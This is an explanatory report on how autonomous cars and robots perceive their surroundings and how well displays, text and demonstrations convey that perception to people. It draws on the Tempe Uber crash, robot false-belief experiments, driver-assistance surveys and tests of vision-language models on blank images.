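# Explaining What an Autonomous System Perceives, and Testing Whether People Understand It

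## What it means to know what a machine perceives

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots act on a scene model, an internal record of their surroundings that software builds from sensor signals and keeps updating. The model contains the objects the software has detected, with a class for each (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position, a predicted motion and often some measure of uncertainty. The people who ride in these machines, supervise them or cross the road in front of them cannot inspect the model, so designers add explanations. An explanation is any display, text, sound or overlay meant to tell a person what the machine has detected or why it acts as it does. Experiments are needed to find out whether an explanation gives people a correct idea of the scene model.

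### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, and a single operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. From then on the scene model always contained something roughly where she was, but never a pedestrian. ("Other" was the system's class for unknown objects.)

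| Seconds before impact | Class in the scene model | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
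| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound; plan to slow gradually |

The operator could see none of this. A tablet on the centre console showed the route and the vehicle's movement, and the system gave no alert when it began to hold back the brakes. Its first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the vehicle's path and noting odd behaviour, but Uber then gave both jobs to the operator.

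A better display might not have saved the woman's life, because the operator was missing what was on the road as well as what was in the scene model. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, before the radar had registered anything, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. Her line of sight was clear throughout, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

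An attentive operator would still have been missing the scene model. She would have seen a person with a bicycle under the streetlights, and nothing in the car would have told her that the software had a stationary unknown object in that spot, or a vehicle keeping to the next lane. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was truly imminent, and not merely because the system had misclassified something, so she would have had to guess whether the car was about to brake. Past drives may have been a poor guide. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the system was driving, yet its design made no allowance for jaywalking. (The investigators did rule out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor in this particular crash.)

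### From sensor to action

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such a vehicle as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Perception is the longest stage, and the case of the woman in Tempe helps explain it.

The Volvo carried one lidar unit, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light and had a range of over 100 metres. It also had eight radars, which do the same with radio waves and reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam, and eleven cameras, which covered the full circle. A camera's range depends on the size and visibility of the object. Video from the car's forward-facing cameras shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, long after the first radar return. Investigators who stood at the site at the same hour found that a person could see considerably better than the video suggests. Weather can limit sensors further. The University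 of York's *Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)* describes a project on driving conditions in which cameras and other usual sensors degrade badly or fail, so its researchers turned to radar and acoustic sensing.

Next, the software has to detect each object by picking out the returns and pixels that belong to it. If it misses an object on the road, that object will be absent from the scene model. It can also register a hazard where none exists, and Uber worried enough about these false alarms to program the one-second delay before emergency braking. In Tempe, the software's detection worked.

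Uber's software did not classify the person consistently. Its four classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. Someone pushing a bicycle on foot has features of both a pedestrian and a bicyclist, so the label kept changing.

Tracking links successive detections of one object so that the system can calculate the object's speed and heading. This system had a flaw that a passenger could not have guessed. Whenever an object's class changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions from its calculation. The woman walked steadily across the road for several seconds, but each time the system relabelled her, the scene model held an object with no earlier positions, and the system took her to be standing still.

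The software then predicted each object's path from its class and history. It assigned each class a typical goal, so it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the system ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but if the software kept classifying them as pedestrians for long enough, it could predict from their speed that they would cross. A scene model can therefore locate an object correctly but predict its path incorrectly.

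Planning can fail even when the scene model is nearly right. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the model placed a bicycle in the car's lane, which was close to the truth. But Uber's rules capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach the braking cap, more than the time left. After its one-second delay, the system still could not avoid the collision within these limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a crash. Control and actuation, the last links, turn a plan into movements of the brakes and steering, and they add delays of their own. It is unclear from the data whether the slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

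A fault at any of these steps looks the same from outside, because the car does not brake. The sensors alone also do not determine what ends up in the scene model. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal, then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the software now classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result deserves some caution because it comes from a company's simulation of its own repair. It still shows how quickly a person's knowledge of such a system can go out of date, since an operator who had learned how the car behaved in March would have been wrong about it by September.

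### Situation awareness and mental models

An older vocabulary for the human side comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness at three levels: perceiving the things around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) applied these levels to passengers in a driving simulator. In one scene, the car slows down in a forest because a deer is standing behind a tree. A passenger who mentions the deer and the slowing has reached the first level. One who says the car is slowing because of the deer has reached the second, and one who adds that the car could hit the deer has reached the third. In the other scene, the car stops at a green light because it has received a warning that an emergency vehicle may cross the junction.

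These answers mix knowledge of the surroundings with knowledge of what the car perceived. A passenger can see the deer by looking out of the window, but saying that the car acted "because of the deer" is a claim about what it detected and responded to. The 16 participants scored significantly higher after seeing a visual explanation, but their scores don't separate what they had learned about the forest from what they had learned about the car.

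Engineers add to the confusion by applying the term to machines. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* treats situation awareness as the link between a vehicle's perception and its planning, and *AI Awareness* (2025) rates autonomous vehicles "high" on it but says they lack self-awareness, social awareness and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Keeping "situation awareness" for people and "scene model" for machines is less confusing. Researchers who study language models also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge that it is being tested, which is a separate subject.

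A mental model is a person's working idea of how a machine operates. It lasts longer than situation awareness, and people use it to work out what the machine has registered at a given moment. The experts Wiegand and colleagues interviewed divided an automated car into perception, deliberation and action. Lay participants named many of the same components but overestimated what the car could do. One wrote that it "is able to foresee dangers".

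Experienced owners build more detailed theories. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who use semi-autonomous cars, one participant had concluded that the car would not avoid "anything that does not look like a cone". Another had watched it swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A third believed that too many moving things at once overloaded the system and made it stop. These are sensible inferences from behaviour, but behaviour alone cannot show whether they are right. A car that drives through a box may have failed to detect it, may have put it in a class that the planner ignores, or may have detected it correctly and planned to carry on.

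### Three things to keep apart

Here, W is the world, M is the machine's scene model, and H is a person's belief about M. At 2.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, W contained a woman walking across the road, but M contained a stationary bicycle. An attentive operator with no further information would most likely have assumed that the car had registered a pedestrian crossing (H). The operator would have been wrong about M despite seeing the road accurately.

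The gap between W and M is a problem for the engineers who build perception systems. Explanations are meant to close the gap between M and H, and they can do so even when M does not match W. An operator who knew that the car had classified a pedestrian as a stationary bicycle would have a correct H even though M was faulty, and would have good reason to take the wheel.

Measuring H is awkward because, when M matches W, people can correctly answer questions about what the machine perceives just by knowing the road. Suppose a researcher asks a passenger what the car has registered for each of 100 objects, and the car has registered 97 of them correctly. A passenger who has no idea how the car works and just names what is outside the window will score 97. So will a passenger who understands the car's perception well but makes three mistakes. The first passenger, though, gets all three of the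 car's errors wrong, and those are the cases in which someone might need to intervene. Tests that pause a task and ask people factual questions about the scene run the same risk if every question is about the road.

A test can distinguish knowing what the machine perceives from knowing what is in the scene only when the machine's scene model differs from what the person can see. They can differ because the machine makes an error or because its sensors detect less or more than the person does. In the second case, the machine need not be wrong. In the simulator study, for example, the car's record included an emergency vehicle that the passenger could not see.

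By the same reasoning, a rider can learn only so much from a display when all goes well. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) suggests that when a vehicle shows the surrounding cars on a screen, a rider can confirm that they and the vehicle represent the scene the same way. That holds for the cars on the screen at that moment, provided that the screen accurately shows the vehicle's scene model. After an hour of seeing cars displayed correctly, the rider still will not know how the software handles a person pushing a bicycle.

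### The perceptual belief problem

In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke define perceptual beliefs as what a robot knows or believes about objects and events based on its perception. They argue that explaining a robot's behaviour depends on people being able to attribute such beliefs to it reliably, and that most people who deal with robots do not understand how robots perceive. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the habit of predicting what something will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so the word "belief" need not imply an inner life. Someone who thinks a robot has detected her will expect it to go around her and act on that expectation.

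The problem is hard because people learn to judge what others perceive by dealing with other people. A person can usually work out what someone across the table can see, since both have much the same eyes. Robots differ from people and from one another, and a robot's casing shows little about what its sensors detect. The consequences extend beyond collisions to how robots explain themselves. Thellman and de Graaf point out in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that a robot which mentions an object in an explanation has to describe it so that the listener can tell which object it means.

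They also found that some people credit a robot with more than a record of its surroundings. In an online survey, 155 participants watched a man or woman try to trick a robot by moving a ball while it looked away, and 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that someone was deceiving it. That is a belief about another mind, whereas the two researchers argue that robots work mainly with beliefs about physical things. An explanation that corrects a person's idea of where the robot has registered the ball would not correct this other mistake.

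Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, borrowed the false-belief task from psychology to study perceptual beliefs directly. A robot watches a ball go into one of two baskets, a curtain closes in front of the robot, and someone moves the ball to the other basket. An onlooker then has to predict which basket the robot will point to. Because the ball has moved, she can't answer just from knowing where it is, and her prediction depends on whether she thinks the robot can see through the curtain.

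## What people assume a machine can see and hear

Anyone who meets a robot for the first time already has a guess about what it can perceive, and an explanation has to start from that guess. The obvious basis for it is the person's own sight and hearing. In four experiments with 155 participants, Thellman and Ziemke tested how far people rely on their own senses in this way. All four used the researchers' false-belief task with a ball and two baskets.

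### The hidden ball

Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot called Pepper doing the task. After the curtain was closed and the ball had been moved to another basket, an experimenter asked Pepper where the ball was, and the robot pointed with one arm.

The study used an eye tracker, rather than questions, to infer what participants expected. A glance at one of the robot's arms before it moved suggests that the participant expected that arm to point. Psychologists have used the same method with two-year-olds. Its advantage with adults is that it can detect an expectation without prompting them to reason about robots.

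The weakness of this eye-movement measure is that many people glance at neither arm. On average, only 38% of the participants in a trial gave a usable eye movement (the range was 27% to 53%), or about a dozen people in a group of 30. The counts may also leave out the most uncertain participants, because someone with no idea what the robot would do had little reason to look at one arm rather than the other.

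In a practice trial, 20 of the 22 people who glanced at an arm glanced at the correct one. They evidently expected Pepper to see where the ball went and point to it. The first two experiments then varied the curtain and the baskets. In the table, the "first basket" is the one that held the ball before the curtain closed.

| Set-up (30 people each) | Meaning of a glance towards the first basket | Meaning of a glance towards the second basket | Result |
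|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain, silent baskets | The robot cannot see through the curtain (like a person) | The robot can see through it | 11 of 13 towards the first |
| Clear curtain, silent baskets | The robot cannot see through the curtain | The robot can see through it (like a person) | 4 of 10 towards the first |
| Blackout curtain, noisy baskets | The robot cannot follow the ball by sound | The robot can follow it (like a person) | 8 of 8 the same way, direction unclear |

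With the blackout curtain, nearly everyone expected Pepper to point to the empty basket. Chance alone would produce a count this lopsided about 2% of the time. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assume a robot's senses resemble their own, and would therefore have mispredicted a robot that could see through the cloth. The Pepper in the videos had no working vision, so none of the predictions was actually right or wrong. But an ordinary camera can't see through a blackout curtain either, so a participant who ignored human eyes and thought only about cameras would have glanced the same way.

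The clear curtain is a better test of the idea, but its results support the idea less. If people simply assumed that the robot saw what they saw, almost all of them should have looked towards the second basket, and only six of ten did. Thellman and Ziemke take this as a sign of great uncertainty about what the robot could see. They may be right, but ten people are too few to tell. Six of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have needed at least 30 people to detect a medium-sized tendency.

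In the hearing experiment, the baskets made distinctive sounds whenever someone opened or closed a lid or dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain who had learned these sounds during the practice trials would have known that the ball had moved. All eight usable glances went the same way, but the published text contradicts itself about which way. According to the method, a glance at the left arm means that the participant thought the robot had not heard the move. In the results, all eight glances are at the left arm, yet Thellman and Ziemke conclude that the participants thought the robot had heard it.

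The researchers repeat this conclusion in their discussion and treat it as their best evidence that people's human-centred assumptions are strong. The results sentence therefore most likely has left and right swapped. If it is correct as printed, the finding reverses, and people who trusted Pepper to see the ball did not trust it to use its hearing. The researchers have put their data online, and checking the raw glances could settle the question. Until someone does, the hearing result is weak evidence for any conclusion.

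None of the experiments tested a human in the robot's place, so they can't show how much worse people are at judging what a robot perceives than what another person perceives. They do make it plausible that newcomers assume a robot sees roughly as a human does, with some doubt about whether it sees quite that well. People also make mistakes in less contrived settings. In a separate study of a robot's field of view, participants who had no indicator of it were right only 66% of the time.

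### A robot's appearance

Pepper has a head, a face and two arms, which may encourage people to assume that it sees as they do. Thellman and Ziemke find little reason to think that their findings depend on this humanlike appearance. They cite a review of two decades of false-belief experiments, in which it made little difference whether the character with the mistaken belief was a doll, a drawing or a real person. This support is not very strong, because children assume that the doll in such a story sees as a person does, and it is uncertain whether people assume the same of a robot.

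Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, varied the robot's appearance directly. They showed each of 180 British participants a picture of one of three robots and introduced it as an autonomous household helper. On a public robot-image database's human-likeness scale of 0 to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a gripper arm, scores 10; Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46; and Nadine, built to look like a woman, scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

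Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot thinks, perceives, wants, feels or chooses. The share of such explanations was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Even the Toyota robot, the least human-looking of the three, got mostly anthropomorphic explanations. Its share was only ten percentage points below Nadine's, although the two robots are near opposite ends of the human-likeness scale.

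Some of that high floor comes from the coding, which counted "The fridge was empty" as perception, on the grounds that the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire. A person could write either sentence about a machine without thinking it has a mind.

Explanations that referred to perception were about equally common for all three robots, and so were the ones that named a human sense, such as "It saw creases in the fabric". But participants were more likely to mention sensors or scanning when they had the Toyota robot in front of them. Kopecka and Such suspect that people choose such words to resist treating the machine as a person. A mechanical look may then remind people that a robot measures its surroundings with instruments.

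That reminder may not help anyone predict what the instruments will miss. The study recorded the explanations people expected, which are weak evidence of what they thought a robot could detect. Someone who writes that Nadine "saw" the creases may have no opinion about whether Nadine could see them in the dark. Kopecka and Such also ran many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call for a confirmatory study.

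People's beliefs about a robot's mind can carry over into how they treat it. In Thellman and de Graaf's online survey, participants who thought the robot knew it was being tricked were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a bargaining task.

### Watching a robot and being told about it

Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment let people correct their first guess. Participants from the two silent set-ups watched five trials in total, and the researchers had scripted the robot to defy expectations. It pointed to the ball every time from behind the blackout curtain, but behaved as if it had not seen the ball move when it was behind the clear one.

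On the first trial, 26% of the usable glances were correct. This is worse than guessing, partly because the robot was scripted in both set-ups to do the opposite of what a person would have done. The share rose to 64% on the second trial, then was 73%, 75% and 69% on the next three. Each trial had only 20 to 26 glances, so the differences between the later trials amount to a few people, and most of the improvement came after a single demonstration.

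Thellman and Ziemke write that people can "tune in" to a robot's perception by watching it. Their participants may have learned something narrower. Someone who noticed that the robot always pointed to the ball could predict the next trial without any idea about curtains or sight. A test of the broader claim would change the situation after the fifth trial, for example by putting a wooden screen in front of the robot, to find out whether people expect it to see through that too.

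In the fourth experiment, a new group of 65 people watched one trial with the blackout curtain, one with the clear curtain and one with the noisy baskets. Before each trial, about half of them read a line or two on the screen about the robot's senses. The message for the blackout curtain stated that the robot "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". The other two messages described things the robot could not do.

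Of the informed group's glances, 24 of 38 were correct (63%), against 16 of 36 (44%) in the group that had read nothing. The difference of 19 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Thellman and Ziemke call verbal information an inefficient tool, which is more than these numbers can bear. The two groups could have produced 195 glances and produced 74, and a difference based on so few is compatible with anything from slight harm to an improvement of about 40 points. (The effect size printed in the paper, 0.32, is also too large for the counts, which give about 0.19.)

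The message did help in the blackout trial, where it raised the share of correct glances by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020). This was one of three separate comparisons, so the result calls for some caution. But it makes sense, because uninformed people were most consistently wrong about the blackout curtain and so had the most room to improve.

People reached about the same level after watching one demonstration (64%) as after reading a line of text (63%). The researchers' summary leans towards watching being more effective, but watching produced the bigger gain largely because those participants started from a lower point. The demonstrations also repeated the exact event that people then had to predict, whereas someone who reads that a robot can see through opaque things still has to work out which basket it will choose. Nobody in these experiments received both a demonstration and a written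 description.

### Teaching people how the robot works

The robot in *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) could learn the names of objects, but its senses were very limited. Its camera identified objects only by black markers attached to them, much as a phone reads a QR code. The robot understood only exact phrases and followed a fixed order of steps.

The 122 participants, all in the United States, watched videos of a person teaching this robot the word "cup". One group first saw a narrated film about the robot's parts and their limits. Another saw a live display beside the lesson. It showed a box around each marker the camera had found, the recognised speech in green or red bubbles, and an icon for the current step. A third group saw both the film and the display, and a fourth saw neither.

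All participants watched one successful lesson and then three failed ones, and had to explain why each had failed. In one, the person held the cup with its marker turned away from the camera. In another, the person said "It is a cup" when the robot could only process "This is a cup". In the third, the person named the cup before showing it.

Across the three failures combined, people who had both the film and the display gave more correct explanations than any other group. People who had only one of them did not do significantly better than people who had neither. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that people who had only seen the film couldn't tell what the robot was doing at a given moment, while those who had only the display didn't know what its boxes and colours meant. They also say that the display alone made two of the failures harder to explain, but in their data neither difference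 from the group without help was significant.

In one case, however, the film alone was enough to improve people's explanations: when the marker faced away from the camera (p = 0.016). This failure was also the easiest to explain overall, which the researchers attributed to people being familiar with scanners and able to watch the mistake happen. The film made clear that the robot recognised only the black markers, and people could evidently apply that fact to an event the film had not shown. The film also covered the limits on speech, but without the display it did not help people explain the failed phrase.

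When the researchers asked participants in the study which components let the robot observe or interact with its surroundings, most people in every group named the camera. Those who had seen the film named the microphone much more often than those who had not. This is a small clue that, without help, people assume a robot can see but are less likely to think of its hearing.

Researchers disagree about what language such teaching should use. Hindemith and colleagues avoided all comparisons with human senses. They rejected the wording "With the microphone, the robot hears the user" because it would imply that the robot hears like a person. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people already describe behaviour in these terms and prefer explanations that use them. Kopecka and Such suggest less human wording when people are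 likely to overestimate a robot.

The experiment with the cup can't settle this, because no group received the same facts in human terms. Participants who explained all three failures rated the robot as less human-like than those who explained none. But understanding the robot may have made it seem less human, or people who already regarded it as a machine may have found the faults more easily. The two recommendations also serve different purposes. "The robot saw the cup" is easy to follow and harmless as long as the robot detects roughly what a person would, but it misleads when a cup is in plain view with its marker turned the wrong way.

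### What drivers think their cars detect

All of these participants watched a robot that was new to them, usually for a few minutes. Owners of cars with driver-assistance systems have had months to observe the sensors at work. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018), in *Vehicle Owners’ Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed such owners for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety institute. They invited 10,000 by mail, and 1,380 responded. All had recently bought a 2016 or 2017 model-year car.

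Blind-spot monitoring warns a driver about vehicles alongside that the mirrors may not show. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Finds Drivers ‘Misusing’ and ‘Misunderstanding’ ADAS Technology* reports that 80% of drivers either did not know the system's limits or were wrong about them. Some thought it monitored the road behind the car, and others thought it could reliably detect bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed.

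The cyclist mistake resembles the one in the curtain experiments. A driver who looks over her shoulder sees a bicycle about as easily as a car, so she has no particular reason to suspect a sensor treats them differently. But the 80% figure combines drivers who didn't know with drivers who were wrong. A driver who is sure the system detects bicycles may not bother to look over her shoulder before changing lanes, while one who doesn't know may still check.

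Owners of cars with automatic emergency braking made another sort of mistake. Shop Owner's *AAA Researches Vehicle Owners’ Experiences, Understanding Of ADAS* reports that 33% of them did not realise that the feature relied on cameras or sensors that dirt, ice or snow could block. These drivers had not thought of the car as having anything that could be covered up, let alone human eyes. Another 40% of drivers in the survey did not understand the limits of emergency braking and of forward collision warning, which only sounds an alert, and many confused the two.

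These numbers are old and describe cars that are now about ten years old. Only about one in seven invited owners took part, and people who answer a long survey about their car may well know more about it than those who don't.

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports a newer survey of 3,466 drivers. It covers two systems that drive continuously: adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers who had bought their car new rated their current understanding of both systems higher than those who had bought used. When the researchers measured understanding directly, they found no such difference, and both groups had a moderate but incomplete grasp of the systems. The respondents came from an online crowdsourcing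 platform, so the results may not hold for drivers in general. The questions also concerned the systems as a whole more than what each sensor picks up.

It is harder to establish whether using a system corrects drivers' ideas about its sensors. Almost three-quarters of the buyers had tried to learn about their adaptive cruise control, most of them by driving with it or reading the manual, and their understanding was still incomplete. But the survey did not test the same drivers before and after months of use, so they may have started out knowing even less.

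Driving probably teaches people less than the hidden-ball videos did. Pepper pointed after every trial, which showed viewers whether they had guessed right. A blind-spot light that stays dark looks the same whether the lane is empty or the sensor has missed a cyclist. The driver can discover the miss only by looking, and she has less reason to look if she trusts the light. Even when a car does something visible, its behaviour can have several explanations, as with the owner who had decided that his car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a cone.

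People who rent or borrow a car have hardly any time to learn by watching. In the 2026 survey, most renters and borrowers whose car had the two systems used them. Few had heard about the systems from the rental company or the car's owner, although borrowers were about twice as likely as renters to have discussed them. Most did not read about them in the manual. When respondents were asked when they would want to learn about such systems, 92% chose when buying a new car and 73% when buying a used one, but fewer were interested when renting or borrowing.

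## Where an explanation of perception comes from and whether it is accurate

A driver can read a display correctly and still misunderstand the car, because the display may not match the information the car acted on. How closely the two match is the display's fidelity. Nobody can judge fidelity from the display alone. It depends on which of the car's internal data the designers use and how they process those data for the screen or loudspeaker.

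An explanation is sound if it is true of the machine, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. In Tempe, a screen showing a pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact would have been correct about the street but unsound, because the car's scene model contained a bicycle. A screen showing a bicycle in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact would have been sound but badly incomplete, because it would have left out the delay before braking.

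A vague explanation can easily be sound without being useful. For example, "There is an object somewhere ahead" would have been true of the scene model throughout the last 5.6 seconds. An explanation also can't be fully complete, because nobody could read everything in the software. Designers therefore have to decide what is relevant, and a passenger who wants reassurance may need different facts from an operator who has to decide whether to brake.

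### From the machine's data to the screen

Many explanations are drawings of the tracked-object list. Software takes each object's class, position and heading from the scene model and places an icon for it on a picture of the road. In a car built as a chain of separate stages, the planner uses the same list, so the drawing starts from information very close to what the car acts on. Turning the list into a picture then reduces fidelity. With a small set of icons, a horse-drawn cart has to appear as a lorry or not at all, and the picture may omit uncertainty and predicted paths. Designers may also smooth the picture so that icons don't flicker. In Tempe, smoothing would have hidden the software's repeated changes in how it classified the woman, which were a clear sign that it was in difficulty.

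A segmentation overlay colours each pixel of the camera image by the class a neural network has given it, such as road, car or person. This makes some errors obvious. If a pedestrian is the same colour as the road, the network has missed that person. But a basic overlay does not show distances, speeds or predicted paths, and it merges two people walking side by side into one patch. It also omits whatever the radar and lidar detected. If the planner works from a separate list of objects, the overlay can be correct even when that list contains errors.

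Saliency maps show which parts of an image mattered most to one output of a network, such as a steering angle. The simplest method calculates |∂y/∂x|, the size of the change in the output y per tiny change in a pixel's brightness x, and highlights the pixels with the highest values. Attention maps look similar, but they show the weights the network uses to combine information from different parts of the image.

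Both maps can come from the network that drives, which is an advantage over a separate overlay. But they show only which parts of the image mattered, not what the network classified them as. A bright patch over the woman in Tempe could have looked the same whether the network had treated her as a pedestrian or as a bicycle. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and dimming a few pixels may have no effect even when removing the whole person would have a large one. A large attention weight in one layer may have little effect on the output if later layers discard the information.

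To produce a template explanation, software inserts a few facts about the scene and the car's action into a fixed sentence, such as "Stopping because [object] is crossing my lane". The explanation leaves out anything the template has no slot for. The word "because" also adds a causal claim that a drawing lacks.

Free-text explanations from a vision-language model have the weakest connection to how the car drives. The model takes an image and a question and generates an answer one word at a time, based on which words are likely given the image and the text so far. The image may have little influence on the answer, and a different system may be driving the car.

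### A template explainer, step by step

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, describe a template explainer that they built for a driving simulator called CARLA and then used in an experiment with passengers. It relies on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The researchers had trained the trees on annotated driving data from an earlier project. Suppose that the car stops behind a cyclist. The algorithm then runs as follows:

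1. It selects one representative tree from the trained set.
2. It feeds the tree a list of numbers describing the car's surroundings, and the tree predicts an action, here "stop".
3. It compares the prediction with the action recorded in the simulator.
4. If the two match, it traces the path of questions that led the tree to "stop".
5. It calculates an importance score for the attribute in each question and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
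6. It merges overlapping conditions. "Closer than 20 metres" and "closer than 8 metres" would become "closer than 8 metres".
7. It puts the result into a template: "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

If the prediction differs from the recorded action, the algorithm skips steps 4 to 7. It then uses predefined rules to choose a road user or signal from the simulator's ground truth, which is its exact record of what is in the virtual street. The chosen road user or signal goes into the same template.

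Even the main branch loses some fidelity. The trees predict the car's action but don't choose it, so their predictions can be checked against what the car does. A match shows that the tree predicted the action correctly, but the car may have acted for a different reason. For example, the car might be stopping for a red light while the tree's path depends on a cyclist waiting at the light. Using one tree also leaves out whatever the others relied on, and the importance threshold makes the explanation shorter but less complete.

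The fallback does more damage because it replaces the machine's information with the truth about the world, so an explanation that describes the street correctly may still misstate what the machine perceived. Passengers can't notice the switch, because the wording is the same. The switch happens when the tree has failed to reproduce the car's behaviour, which is when a listener would most need a warning that the explanation is a guess. A real car could still run the comparison in step 3, because it records its own actions, but it has no perfect record of the street to fall back on.

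This was a reasonable shortcut for an experiment that only needed sensible sentences at the right moments. Omeiza and colleagues also edited the sentences afterwards to add perception errors that no perception system had made. They changed one explanation of 22 in one drive and 12 of 24 in another, for instance by calling a car a van. In a third drive, they made every sentence vague by calling all cycles, motorbikes and cars "vehicle" and calling a traffic light a "traffic sign" without stating its colour. A system that had mistaken a cyclist for a motorbike could give that explanation without saying anything false.

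### Separate outputs for the screen and the steering

An end-to-end driving network is a single large network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Training adjusts all of it together, and it need not contain a list of objects. To show the surrounding traffic on a screen, engineers can add a second output, train it on labelled objects and let it share the network's early layers with the steering output. The two outputs can then disagree. The screen may show a pedestrian even though the same pixels had almost no effect on the steering, or the car may slow for something the screen doesn't show.

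Tesla has moved toward end-to-end driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, contrasted its end-to-end network with competitors' systems, which mostly separate perception, planning and control. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier recommended in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* that people who know nothing about computer vision look at the car's screen to "see if the car knows what's going on". That is good advice if the planner uses the objects on the screen. Neither man's statement establishes which output produces the picture in a current Tesla, so an owner can't infer from either that a pedestrian on the screen affects the steering.

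Motional, another developer of self-driving cars, acknowledges that people often call neural networks "black boxes". Its engineers, working with researchers at MIT, have proposed a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network to make these networks easier to interpret. The company promotes the method by describing a car that could tell people "exactly what it was thinking", and so promises very accurate explanations.

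The same split can occur when the extra output is text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some designs in which a model generates an explanation and a path from the same visual features, but the path does not depend on the explanation. A practical reason for this is that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. But the model may then produce text that describes the car as yielding to a pedestrian and a path that does not yield.

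### Plausible answers without a picture

A simple way to test whether a text explanation depends on the camera is to remove the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes, using clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, a splash of water or a failed camera) and completely black images.

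OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost as well when the images were replaced with black ones. Its suggested actions for the car scored 75.8 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones, and its predictions of what other road users would do scored 51.3 and 49.1. Another language model graded these answers and may have rewarded ones that merely sounded sensible. But GPT-4o also did no better with the image on multiple-choice questions about objects in the scene, answering 59.0% correctly with it and 59.5% without. Guessing would give about 33%, and people who could see the image answered 93.3% correctly.

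A model can beat chance without seeing the image because the questions contain clues. They name the camera and the object's position in its image, and a car in a given position is more likely to be doing some things than others. A model can also benefit from guessing common answers. In the data behind the benchmark, about 79% of the answers about the car's own next move were "going straight", although Xie and colleagues rebalanced their selection. One model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "going ahead" whatever was in the image.

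Some other models scored much lower without the image. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. Scores so far below chance suggest that these models often declined to choose, which is the right response to a black picture. GPT-4o's equal scores with and without the image show that a good score on such questions is poor evidence that a model used the camera. They don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the image, since it may have got different questions right each time.

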